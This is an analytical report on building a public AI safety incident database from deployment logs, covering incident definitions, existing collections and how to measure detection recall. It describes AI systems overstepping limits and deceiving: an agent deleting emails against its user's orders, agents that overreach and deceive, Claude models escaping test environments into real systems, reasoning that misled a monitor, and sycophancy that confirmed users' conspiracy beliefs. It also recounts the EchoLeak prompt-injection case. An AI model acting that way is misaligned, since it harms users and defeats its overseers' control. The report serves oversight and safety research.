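# Building a public database of AI safety incidents from the logs of deployed systems

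## What system logs record and what existing incident databases miss

Companies that run AI systems keep logs: stored records of what users typed, what the system answered, what it did with other software, and technical data such as the time and the version of the model. Most of this material never leaves the company. A public database of AI safety incidents drawn from logs would bring a small, selected part of it into the open. Each record in the database would describe one incident, meaning an event that links an AI system to harm, or one failure that keeps recurring. (Definitions of "incident" differ, and the next section compares them.)

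The idea of an AI incident database comes from aviation, healthcare and industrial plants, which have formal systems for reporting accidents and near misses (events that did no harm but could foreseeably have done so). Investigators use the reports to find and correct causes and patterns, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) describe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. The literature review in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that most people who write about AI governance want something similar for AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, goes further and raises the possibility of a mandatory repository of first-hand reports under federal oversight.

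Logs would supply first-hand evidence. When a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice, a newspaper can report what happened to the person, but the log records the full exchange, the exact model version and any reaction from the safety system.

### What a log contains and who holds it

The log of a chat holds the user's messages, the replies, and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the company places ahead of every conversation. It also holds timestamps, an identifier for the model, and codes that stand for the user and the session. The part that covers one conversation from start to end is called a transcript. The system prompt is important to record because it can cause an incident. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The users' messages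 and the replies alone would not have shown that the system prompt was the cause.

An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing or running code, and its log is far larger. Ezell and colleagues want companies to store the inputs and outputs of every component: the web pages and files the model read, its written reasoning, each tool call and its result, and the results of any filter that checked the traffic. Their example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft then fixed. A malicious email could lead the assistant to disclose confidential data. The public advisories describe the flaw only in outline. Ezell and colleagues write that investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning to establish why the assistant complied.

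Even a complete log does not record everything about an incident. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Snapshots of an agent's browser may not show what the user agreed to in an earlier session. The log also ends when the conversation ends, so it usually records what led to the harm but not the harm itself. The volume of logs can also make them hard to analyse. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack involving many agents using about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared board. It had to delegate much of the analysis, and a small fraction of the activity was missing from its data.

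Who holds the log depends on how people reach the model. If they use a chatbot run by the provider, the company that develops the model or offers it to others, that company has nearly everything. If a bank builds the model into its own customer service, the bank is a deployer. The provider may then hold the requests that reached the model, while the bank knows who the customer was and what its software did with the answer. Some deployers rent models through a cloud company, whose servers may then hold the logs on terms set by contract. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own machines may have the only copy of the logs. Users also hold some of the evidence, such as the list of accounts and permissions they gave an agent.

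Companies do not keep all this for long. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also let approved customers sign agreements under which the company stored nothing unless the law required it. These terms limit what a database could contain. After a month, most of the remaining records are ones the company's own detectors flagged, so it is too late to search for harms that nobody had thought to look for. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies store everything for a default period, extend that period when an investigation needs it, and keep records longer where agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions.

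Detection of this kind leaves a flag on the transcript to mark that it may show an incident. The flag can come from a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), a user or a human reviewer. For example, ChatGPT users who report a problem can include the conversation's identifier, which lets OpenAI find the matching log. Somebody still has to read the flagged transcript and decide whether it shows an incident.

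### The public collections

None of the main public collections of AI incidents starts from logs. The best known is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which a US non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, runs with open submissions and human editors. It is modeled on the transport sector's accident repositories, according to its *About* page. Every incident in it is based on one or more published reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives its size in March 2026 as 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, using figures from the MIT tracker described below. By September the incident numbers on the AIID's front page had reached 1697, and its *Large language model developers* page has since listed an Incident 1783.

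The number of new incidents in the database rose from 108 in the three months to January 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*) to 148 between May and July. Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, warns against reading such figures as a measure of harm. The summer batch contains a cluster of cases from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He has a large influence on the database as a whole, which credits him with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93.

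The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has automated the work, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. They classify each group first from a summary and then article by article, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary and severity rating from three articles. The OECD does not independently verify the result. Its page says the system finds around ten incidents and hazards a day in one place and thirty in another.

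In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 entries, more than ten times the AIID's total, but the two figures measure different things. The monitor's entries for 1 December include a forecast of a collapse in asset prices, a credit-rating agency's stress test and a plan to put a data centre into orbit, none of which involved harm to anyone. Another entry from that day combines real breaches of Canadian government services and a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network as a single incident, so anyone who counts incidents from the listing counts a test as a harm.

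AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) indexes much the same public reporting by a different method, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues). AIAAIC held over 4,500 reports when Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) drew on it for their dataset, *RiskNet*.

The fourth collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and add a risk category, severity scores for ten kinds of harm and a rating of the model's own confidence. This makes the AIID easier to analyse, but the tracker finds no incidents itself, so it has every gap in the AIID's sources.

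### What news reports leave out

The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* describes the collection as representative of "public incidents", those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover. Submissions from the public broaden the coverage somewhat, but they are usually links to published articles. *RiskNet* can also find only what somebody published, even though it starts from hundreds of millions of news items.

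Coverage favours events with a victim and a story. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's analysis of the AIID, the most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos, and 51% of the reported incidents were intentional. These figures may fairly reflect what reaches the press, but there is little reason to think they reflect what goes wrong in ordinary use, where an assistant invents a test result or an agent deletes the wrong folder and the user moves on without reporting it.

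Even when the press reports an incident, the technical details are often missing. The AIID's core fields are a title, a description, a date, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the system involved, with no standard field for the prompt, the output or the model version. Paeth and colleagues give the example of repeated accidents with the same model of car. One may result from unexpected braking and another from a misread stop sign, but the reports often lack the details needed to tell them apart. The problem is worse for chatbots, because a fault that occurs in a tiny share of conversations can affect thousands of people in much the same way, and the press may describe only one of those cases.

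News reports also do not record how many times a system was used and nothing went wrong. The OECD notes that AI incidents have attracted more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Because that share is based on news stories rather than uses, it does not show whether a given chatbot harms one user in a thousand or one in ten million. A provider can at least attempt that calculation, because its logs also include the harmless conversations.

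### The nearest substitutes for logs

Outsiders have had some access to real conversations. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with 25 models, gathered from a free demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two models. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues released WildChat, about a million conversations with ChatGPT models, from people who got free access in exchange for consent to publication. Both datasets contain the prompts, the outputs, the name of the model and plenty of uneventful chats, which is exactly what the news collections lack. They are history now. The models are several generations old, agents hardly appear, and people who know that a chat may become public will probably keep some things out of it. (Many did not, and the section on privacy returns to the personal data in these sets.)

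A more recent approach is to collect transcripts that users post themselves. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for signs of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the user or developer did not intend. The team gathered 3,391,950 posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026, all of which mentioned AI and included an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420. A stronger one scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9, and 895 posts reached the threshold of 5. After merging posts about the same event, the team had 698 incidents.

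In one case from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, an agent with access to an inbox deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user told it to stop. Incident 1542 in the AI Incident Database (AIID), dated 23 February 2026, appears to describe the same event, but the AIID did not add it until the May to July batch. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their cases in the AIID.

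The 698 cases need careful interpretation because the label covers behaviour that only resembles scheming or might precede it, and 516 of them scored exactly 5, a grade that allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility. To check the scoring, two people rated 52 posts, and the model agreed with their consensus slightly more (0.77, where 1 is perfect) than they agreed with each other (0.70). This suggests the scores are consistent, but not that the screenshots are genuine. The monthly count rose from 65 to 319 while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7 times, so a larger volume of posts does not by itself explain the rise. Wider use of agents or a growing habit of posting good evidence might explain it, but nobody can separate these from a change in the models without knowing how many agents were running. X also over-represents programmers,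 and employees with confidential transcripts mostly cannot post them.

Companies' accounts of their own systems come closest to what the logs record, because the people who write them have read the logs. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI publicly explained that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have caused the problem together. No outsider could have worked that out from news reports. But companies decide which failures to write about and how much to show. The full transcripts they publish mostly come from cases where no customer was involved. Anthropic, for example, has published transcripts of simulations in which agents covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud, and states that these are not real-world incidents.

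Independent evaluators fill part of the gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived. No agent in the catalogue took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs. This is only weak evidence that logs are reliable, because an agent that had erased its traces would be unlikely to end up in a catalogue.

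### From log to public record

A database built on the logs themselves would have to take each case through these steps:

1. Decide which events count as incidents and which as near misses.
2. Search the logs for them, and estimate how many the search missed.
3. Write a record for each incident or recurring failure, and label it.
4. Remove or alter the details that point to a person.
5. Publish the record without content that would help someone do harm.

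Some cases need action before the fifth step, because the law may give a company only days to notify a regulator, or a transcript may show a person who is in danger now. The sequence also needs an organisation to run it and companies willing to send that organisation candid reports.

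## Deciding what counts as an incident

A log-based database has no agreed definition of "incident" to adopt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on the term as of July 2025, and governments have added more definitions since. The same log can contain an incident under one definition and none under another, largely because the definitions differ on whether harm must already have happened.

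### Five definitions

The AI Incident Database (AIID) has one of the widest definitions of an incident. It admits an event if someone alleges that it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, and an AI system played a part. To judge whether the system played a part, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) advises editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. Deliberate misuse counts, so a deepfake used in a scam qualifies even if the software worked as designed. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm, such as a worker who cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually does not count. Risks that have not yet produced an event, such as a newly found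 weakness in a type of model, go into a separate class called "issues".

The OECD requires actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm can be to health (including mental health), critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, a category that includes near misses. The AIID therefore counts the robot that a worker stops in time as an incident, while the OECD counts it as a hazard.

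The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which deals with AI in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, counts only significant, large-scale breaches of rights and excludes harm from users' errors or unexpected use. Indirect harm does count, for example when a system misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis.

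California's term is "critical safety incident". The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies it to frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
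- a loss of control over the model causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Deception of this kind counts even if it harms nobody, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. New York has since adopted California's definition, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

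The newest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The document uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task, or the measures that keep it under human oversight. The event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company, and it can occur in development, evaluation or ordinary use. A "control near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

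### Uninstructed actions and attacks

The three agencies count an action as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an attacker plants instructions in a document and an agent follows them, the agent's actions count as instructed. The same applies if someone deliberately built a backdoor into the model, meaning a hidden tendency to misbehave on a particular cue. EchoLeak, the flaw that let a malicious email extract confidential data from Microsoft's assistant, would therefore not qualify as a control incident.

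The agencies also separate control incidents, where the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, where a computer system or its information is the target. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network without being directed to.

It is useful to distinguish actions an agent takes unprompted from those it is manipulated into taking, because the remedies differ. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an agent that crosses a boundary unprompted can produce much the same headlines as a manipulated model. Manipulation calls for better defences against hostile input, while an uninstructed action points to a problem with the model's training, instructions or permissions. A database that mixed the two could not show which was becoming more common.

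Reviewers cannot always tell from a log whether an agent was instructed to act as it did. If the log leaves out the pages and files the agent read, an action prompted by an instruction planted in them will look uninstructed. A backdoor is even harder to detect, because it is in the model itself and its trigger may look like ordinary text. Careful reviewers would therefore record that they found no instruction in the log, rather than that nobody gave one.

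A public database has good reason to include both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and to label the cause of each incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) already covers both.

### Outputs without consequences

Except for the control incident and California's clause on deception, these definitions depend on what happened, or nearly happened, to somebody, and logs seldom record that. The AIID partly avoids this problem by recording allegations from journalists or court filings, but most logs contain no allegations. The AIAAIC repository's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event that "becomes public", so it excludes everything that only the company has seen.

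Causation can also be hard to establish. Under the European Commission's draft, the test is whether the harm would have occurred without the incident or malfunction. Even if a company learns that a user took a dangerous dose after talking to its chatbot, the transcript may not show whether the user had already decided to take it.

Agent logs are better evidence because they record the action itself, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. The definition of a control incident also suits logs well, since a complete log contains both the operator's instructions and the agent's actions. But it excludes nearly everything that goes wrong in an ordinary chat.

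### Six constructed cases

The table applies the five definitions to invented cases in which each law covers the system involved and the AIID has a public source to cite.

| Case | AIID incident | OECD incident | EU serious incident | California critical safety incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot tells a user that a dangerous dose of a heart drug is safe, and the chat ends | No, an issue | No, a hazard | No | No | No |
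| A chatbot refuses to help a user stalk a former partner | No | No | No | No | No |
| A chatbot gives 4,000 users the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit, and three report losing money | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No | No |
| A user tricks a chatbot into writing a message and defrauds a relative with it | Yes | Yes | Only if the misuse was foreseeable and the harm serious | No | No |
| An agent deletes a folder against instructions, then restores it | Usually not | No, a hazard | No | No | Yes, if significant |
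| A model in a simulation hides a change to some code from its monitor | No | No, arguably a hazard | No | No, if the test was designed to elicit this | Unclear |

The medical case shows the difficulty most clearly because the transcript would be the same whether or not the user relied on the wrong answer. Atherton and McGregor normally treat a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an issue or a product error, but if the user took the dose and died, the OECD would class it as a serious incident.

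The refusal is easier, because the safeguard worked and nothing harmful reached anyone. (The transcript may still show that the former partner is in danger, which is a separate question from whether it belongs in the database.)

The definitions differ on how much it matters that the user in the fraud case tricked the system. The trickery rules out a control incident, because an adversary directed the system. Under the EU definition, it raises the question of whether the provider could have foreseen the misuse. Under the AIID and OECD definitions, it makes no difference. Their approach suits a public database better, because the relative lost the money whether or not the user tricked the system.

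How the AIID would classify the folder case depends on who repaired the damage. If a colleague had restored the folder from a backup, the AIID could treat the event as near harm. Because the agent restored it, the event looks more like the robot that shuts itself down. This distinction seems too strict for a database built from logs. The agent had already destroyed something against instructions, and it could undo this only because the data happened to be recoverable.

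Failures in tests raise a different problem, because a simulation can show how a model tends to behave without exposing any member of the public to that behavior. The AIID normally excludes failures that stay inside testing. The three agencies do include evaluations, but it is unclear whether a model "compromises" a control that exists only in the simulation. The answer is clearer when a test has effects outside the test environment, as when an Anthropic model under test filed visa applications on a live US government website.

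### One record or 4,000

The wrong benefit deadline could be entered as one record or as 4,000, one for each affected user. Suppose the database already holds 100 records of single events, 60 of them about self-harm. With one record for the error, the total is 101 and self-harm makes up 59% of it. With 4,000, the total is 4,100 and the share for self-harm drops to 1.5%, although nothing about self-harm has changed. If the provider then corrects the error and the next year is otherwise identical, the total would fall to 100 either way. That would look like a 98% improvement in safety if each user had a record, but only a 1% improvement if the error had a single record.

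Neither total is a good measure of risk. If there is a record for every user, a company looks worse when it has more customers or searches its logs more thoroughly. An error that misled thousands of people has the same weight as one that misled one person if each gets a single record. The total also depends on how editors group events, because an error that occurs in five languages could produce five records if they open one for each language.

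The size of an apparent rise in incidents can depend on whether one counts database entries or the cases they represent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports two AIID entries for 2024, and twelve for 2025, on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. It also estimates how many cases each entry represents, which gives a total of two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Six of the 2025 entries describe individual people, so nearly all of that year's total comes from the other six, which are three safety tests and three entries that combine many cases. A reader could therefore report a sixfold rise or a rise of at least 5,000-fold from the same database, and neither figure would show how much more dangerous chatbots had become.

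In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), AIID editors McGregor, Paeth and Lam considered a facial recognition system at a checkpoint that repeatedly misidentifies people. They expected that processing every misidentification by hand would overwhelm editors. Their solution was the "variant", a further event with the same system, the same causes and similar harm. Each variant gets a number under the original incident.

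A company with logs can simplify this by writing one record for each recurring failure and stating how many times it occurred. The natural way to count occurrences is by transcript, with the number of users listed separately, because 4,000 people might ask about the deadline in 4,600 conversations. A person who suffered distinct harm can have a separate, linked record, much as Atherton and McGregor allow for a single event within a larger campaign. The total must exclude these linked records, or the database would count the same event twice. The main record should also give the number of transcripts searched, because a count of failures means little without the number of uses.

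### Whether to include near misses

The best-known argument for including near misses comes from aviation. *Defining an "AI Incident"*, a page on the AI Incident Database (AIID), calls a small cockpit fire an "incident" if the crew quickly puts it out and an "accident" if it burns them. Investigators study both. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and the AIID attributes aviation's safety partly to this continual self-examination.

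The same reasoning applies to AI. An agent that deletes a folder with a backup may have the same fault as one that deletes a folder without a backup, and the difference in outcome is luck. Since the press rarely covers near misses, logs may be the only source for most of them. Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. The EU's reporting rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover some of this information, but according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers supply it where they can reasonably connect it to a serious incident. The information therefore usually arrives after the harm has happened.

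The case against counting events that could cause harm is that there would be too many reports. The European Commission says it focuses on serious incidents so that authorities don't receive reports that require no action from them. Suppose a provider handles a billion conversations a month and one in 100,000 contains advice that could foreseeably injure someone. Reviewing those 10,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly ten people working full time. A company of that size can afford ten reviewers, so the workload alone is a weak objection.

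A stronger objection to counting foreseeable harm is that it would let in too much noise. Almost any wrong answer about medicine could foreseeably hurt somebody, and the important cases would be hard to find in a database that accepted every such answer. Companies would also interpret "foreseeably" differently, and the most conscientious would appear to have the worst products because they would report more incidents. Others might fill the database with refused requests to publicize their safeguards.

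Both objections are much weaker if the database groups recurring failures and defines near misses narrowly. Grouping could turn 10,000 candidates into far fewer records. A suitable test for a near miss is whether a harmful output reached someone, or a harmful action took effect, before something prevented or reversed the harm. This test excludes the refusal and includes the deleted folder.

A category below "incident" may also make companies more willing to report events. McGregor and colleagues argue that it lets companies disclose an event first and classify it later.

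### An admission rule in three grades

A workable rule would grade events by what the evidence shows about their outcome. To enter the database at all, an event must involve a real person or a real system, and the AI system must have delivered a harmful output or taken a harmful action. For an agent, breaking a significant limit that its operator set is enough. The grades are:

1. Harmful output: the output or action could foreseeably cause a harm that the reviewer can name, and there is no evidence of what happened next.
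2. Near miss: there is evidence that the harm did not happen, for example because a pharmacist noticed the dangerous dose.
3. Confirmed harm: there is evidence that the harm happened, and that it probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The evidence may come from the log, if the user returns and describes the result, or from a complaint, a court filing or a deployer's own systems.

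Under this rule, the medical advice is a harmful output, the deleted folder is a near miss, and the fraud is a confirmed harm, with the user's deception labelled as a cause. The database excludes the refusal and the simulation, though it could keep a separate list of test results. If an agent under test reaches a real system, the event counts as an incident and is labelled as having begun in a test.

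The wrong deadline needs one record that breaks down the outcomes. If 4,000 users each asked once, and three of them lost money while twelve wrote back that they had checked the date elsewhere in time, the record would list three confirmed harms, twelve near misses and 3,985 harmful outputs. Counting all 4,000 as confirmed harms would greatly exaggerate the known harm.

Severity needs a label separate from the grades, because a confirmed harm might be a lost afternoon while a harmful output might be advice to take a lethal dose. The grades also don't determine whether the law requires a report, since each law has its own threshold. They make it easier to compare the database with other collections. Only confirmed harms correspond to the OECD's incidents, while the AIID's incidents roughly match near misses and confirmed harms together.

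Most records will probably stay in the lowest grade, because companies seldom learn what a user did after a chat. When new evidence changes a grade, the record should keep the old grade and the date of the change. Otherwise a company that starts following up cases more carefully will seem to be causing more harm.

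## Searching the logs and estimating how much was missed

No provider can pay people to read every transcript, so software has to pick out candidates for the database. Any such search misses some incidents and wrongly flags some harmless conversations. A provider that measures how often its search makes each kind of mistake can estimate how common a problem is.

### The stages of a search

Sidhu and colleagues describe how providers already monitor their systems in layers. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as the model runs, slower classifiers re-examine what the filters flagged, and other programs periodically go through the stored logs for failures that the fast filters cannot detect. A search for a public database can follow much the same pattern:

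1. A cheap filter runs over every transcript. It may be a small classifier or a simple rule, such as a search for commands that delete files.
2. A stronger language model reads each flagged transcript in full and compares it with the admission rule.
3. A person reads whatever the model kept, decides whether it qualifies and assigns a grade.

Two other sources of cases bypass the filter. Users report problems, and reviewers read a random sample of all transcripts, flagged or not. The sample rarely contains an incident, but it gives some idea of what the filter misses.

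The filter should score whole conversations where the budget allows. In a May 2026 account of its work on self-harm and violence, OpenAI noted that signs of risk can be subtle and spread across many messages. A filter that scores each message separately may miss these signs.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose a provider searches 10 million transcripts for one type of incident that truly occurs in 1 in 10,000 of them (its prevalence), or 1,000 true cases. The filter flags 90% of the true cases (its recall) and 0.5% of the harmless transcripts (its false positive rate). The second stage has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. Precision is the share of the remaining transcripts that are true cases.

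| Stage | True cases | Harmless transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | 900 | 49,995 | 1.8% |
| After the second stage | 855 | about 500 | 63% |

More than 98% of the filter's flags are false, even though it sounds accurate, because there are nearly 10,000 harmless transcripts for every true case. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

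The second stage makes human review feasible. At ten minutes per transcript, reading everything the filter flagged would take about 8,500 hours, while reading what the second stage kept would take about 226. However, the second stage also discards 145 true cases, which no person then reviews.

A provider can recover some of those cases by lowering the filter's threshold. If this raised the filter's recall to 95% and its false positive rate to 1%, about 902 true cases and 1,000 false ones would reach the human reviewers. The change would add 47 incidents, but reviewers would spend about 91 more hours reading, and the second model would have to run on twice as many transcripts. This would be worth the extra work for advice that could kill someone but not for small billing errors, so each risk category needs its own threshold.

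The results of the example depend on its error rates. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) assumed in part of its analysis that a model reviewing agents' work would have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. When it tested such a reviewer on 161 prompts, the rates were 55% and 5.2%. If the second stage of the example had those measured rates, 493 true cases and about 2,600 false ones would remain, and precision would be 16% instead of 63%. The reviewer tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, an old model by now, and current models probably do better, but a provider still has to measure its own reviewer on its own transcripts.

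### When the stages make the same mistakes

The 63% figure is also correct only if the two stages err independently. They often don't, because the harmless transcripts that the filter flags are the ones that most resemble incidents, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a nurse's question about fatal doses. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations may wrongly flag 10% of these. About 5,000 false cases would then remain after the second stage, and precision would fall to 15%.

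When a provider uses one model to check what another has missed, errors that both models make are harder to notice because the cases they both miss are not counted. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as checkers and found that all 14 missed the same 26% of invalid labels. If the models had erred independently and equally often, each would have had to miss about 91% of the invalid labels to produce that result. Adding more models to a search may therefore improve recall much less than expected.

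Sometimes detection fails because of how a provider connects the stages. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The three work for the company that makes the agent, and they studied the deployed system using generated conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, none of which the built-in quality check had flagged. Yet in a larger set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check had noted a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring form had no category for errors such as a wrong order, so it filed nearly all of them under "brand voice", and the final pass-or-fail decision did not use those scores.

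Most of the defects that the check missed can be recognised only by comparing several messages. In one test, the customer mentions a dairy allergy halfway through the conversation, then asks to confirm the order anyway. The final reply may look polite, and a reviewer will see the danger only if they remember that the basket contains milk. The study is small, but the same difficulty should arise wherever an agent carries out a task over many steps.

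Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A second person should therefore reread a sample of the flags that the first reviewer dismissed.

### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's 2026 search of its own transcripts went wrong at an earlier stage, when the company chose what to search. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on three occasions a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

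That review covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have had internet access. In a September follow-up, Anthropic said that the AI agent it used for the search had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Even a perfect classifier would have missed this incident in July because nobody had given the classifier those transcripts, and measuring recall on the original 141,000 would not have revealed the gap.

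Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, as well as transcripts from many other evaluations, training environments and subagents (agents that carry out part of a task for another agent). Anthropic describes this as material from testing and training, so the result doesn't cover customers' conversations. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

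Finding the four incidents again is a useful but weak check on recall. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. When Claude reviews Claude, the reviewer may also share the errors of the model it reviews. Anthropic tested one of its new monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, on the original incidents. It would have missed the most serious one, because the model's reasoning misled the monitor about whether the systems under attack were real. Monitors that can block an action before it runs caught this behaviour reliably, which is a reason to use more than one type of monitor.

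The number of incidents a search reports also depends on the severity threshold. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe and says they had minimal impact. Some would probably still qualify under the admission rule in the previous section, because a model under test had reached a real system. A provider that reports "no further incidents" should therefore state the severity threshold it used.

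Before these discoveries, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over. Sampling works well for measuring common problems but often misses rare ones. If a provider reviews 5% of its transcripts, it has a 95% chance of overlooking an incident that happened once.

### What people report that monitors miss

Automated monitors miss many failures that people notice. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft records from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The monitors also had a higher false alarm rate for generative AI (11.0% against 3.8%). This was partly because the generative AI services were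 new, with nearly half still in development or preview, and because Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from those for other systems.

Most of the incidents behind this figure were technical failures, so it should not be read as the share of safety incidents that monitors miss. Among the severe incidents that the team examined closely, about half involved slow or unavailable services, and 14.5% involved bad output, including 3.8% in which a content filter malfunctioned. The 38.3% also excludes anything that neither people nor monitors noticed. It is still relevant to a log-based database because Chen and colleagues found that users were often the ones who identified bad output, the type of failure the database most needs to record.

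Sidhu and colleagues add that providers and deployers cannot see some harms because the effects are spread thinly or occur elsewhere. If an agent sends a defamatory letter to a third party, the log may show ordinary drafting, and only the recipient knows that the contents are false. If the database accepted reports from people who had never used the system, its operators could ask the provider to look for the matching transcript.

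But users tend not to report an answer they like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations with Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they had moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over important personal decisions. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were the target of a conspiracy, which gave them no reason to complain. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between how common harmful content was on the image-sharing platform Pinterest and how often users reported it.

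### Measuring what the search missed

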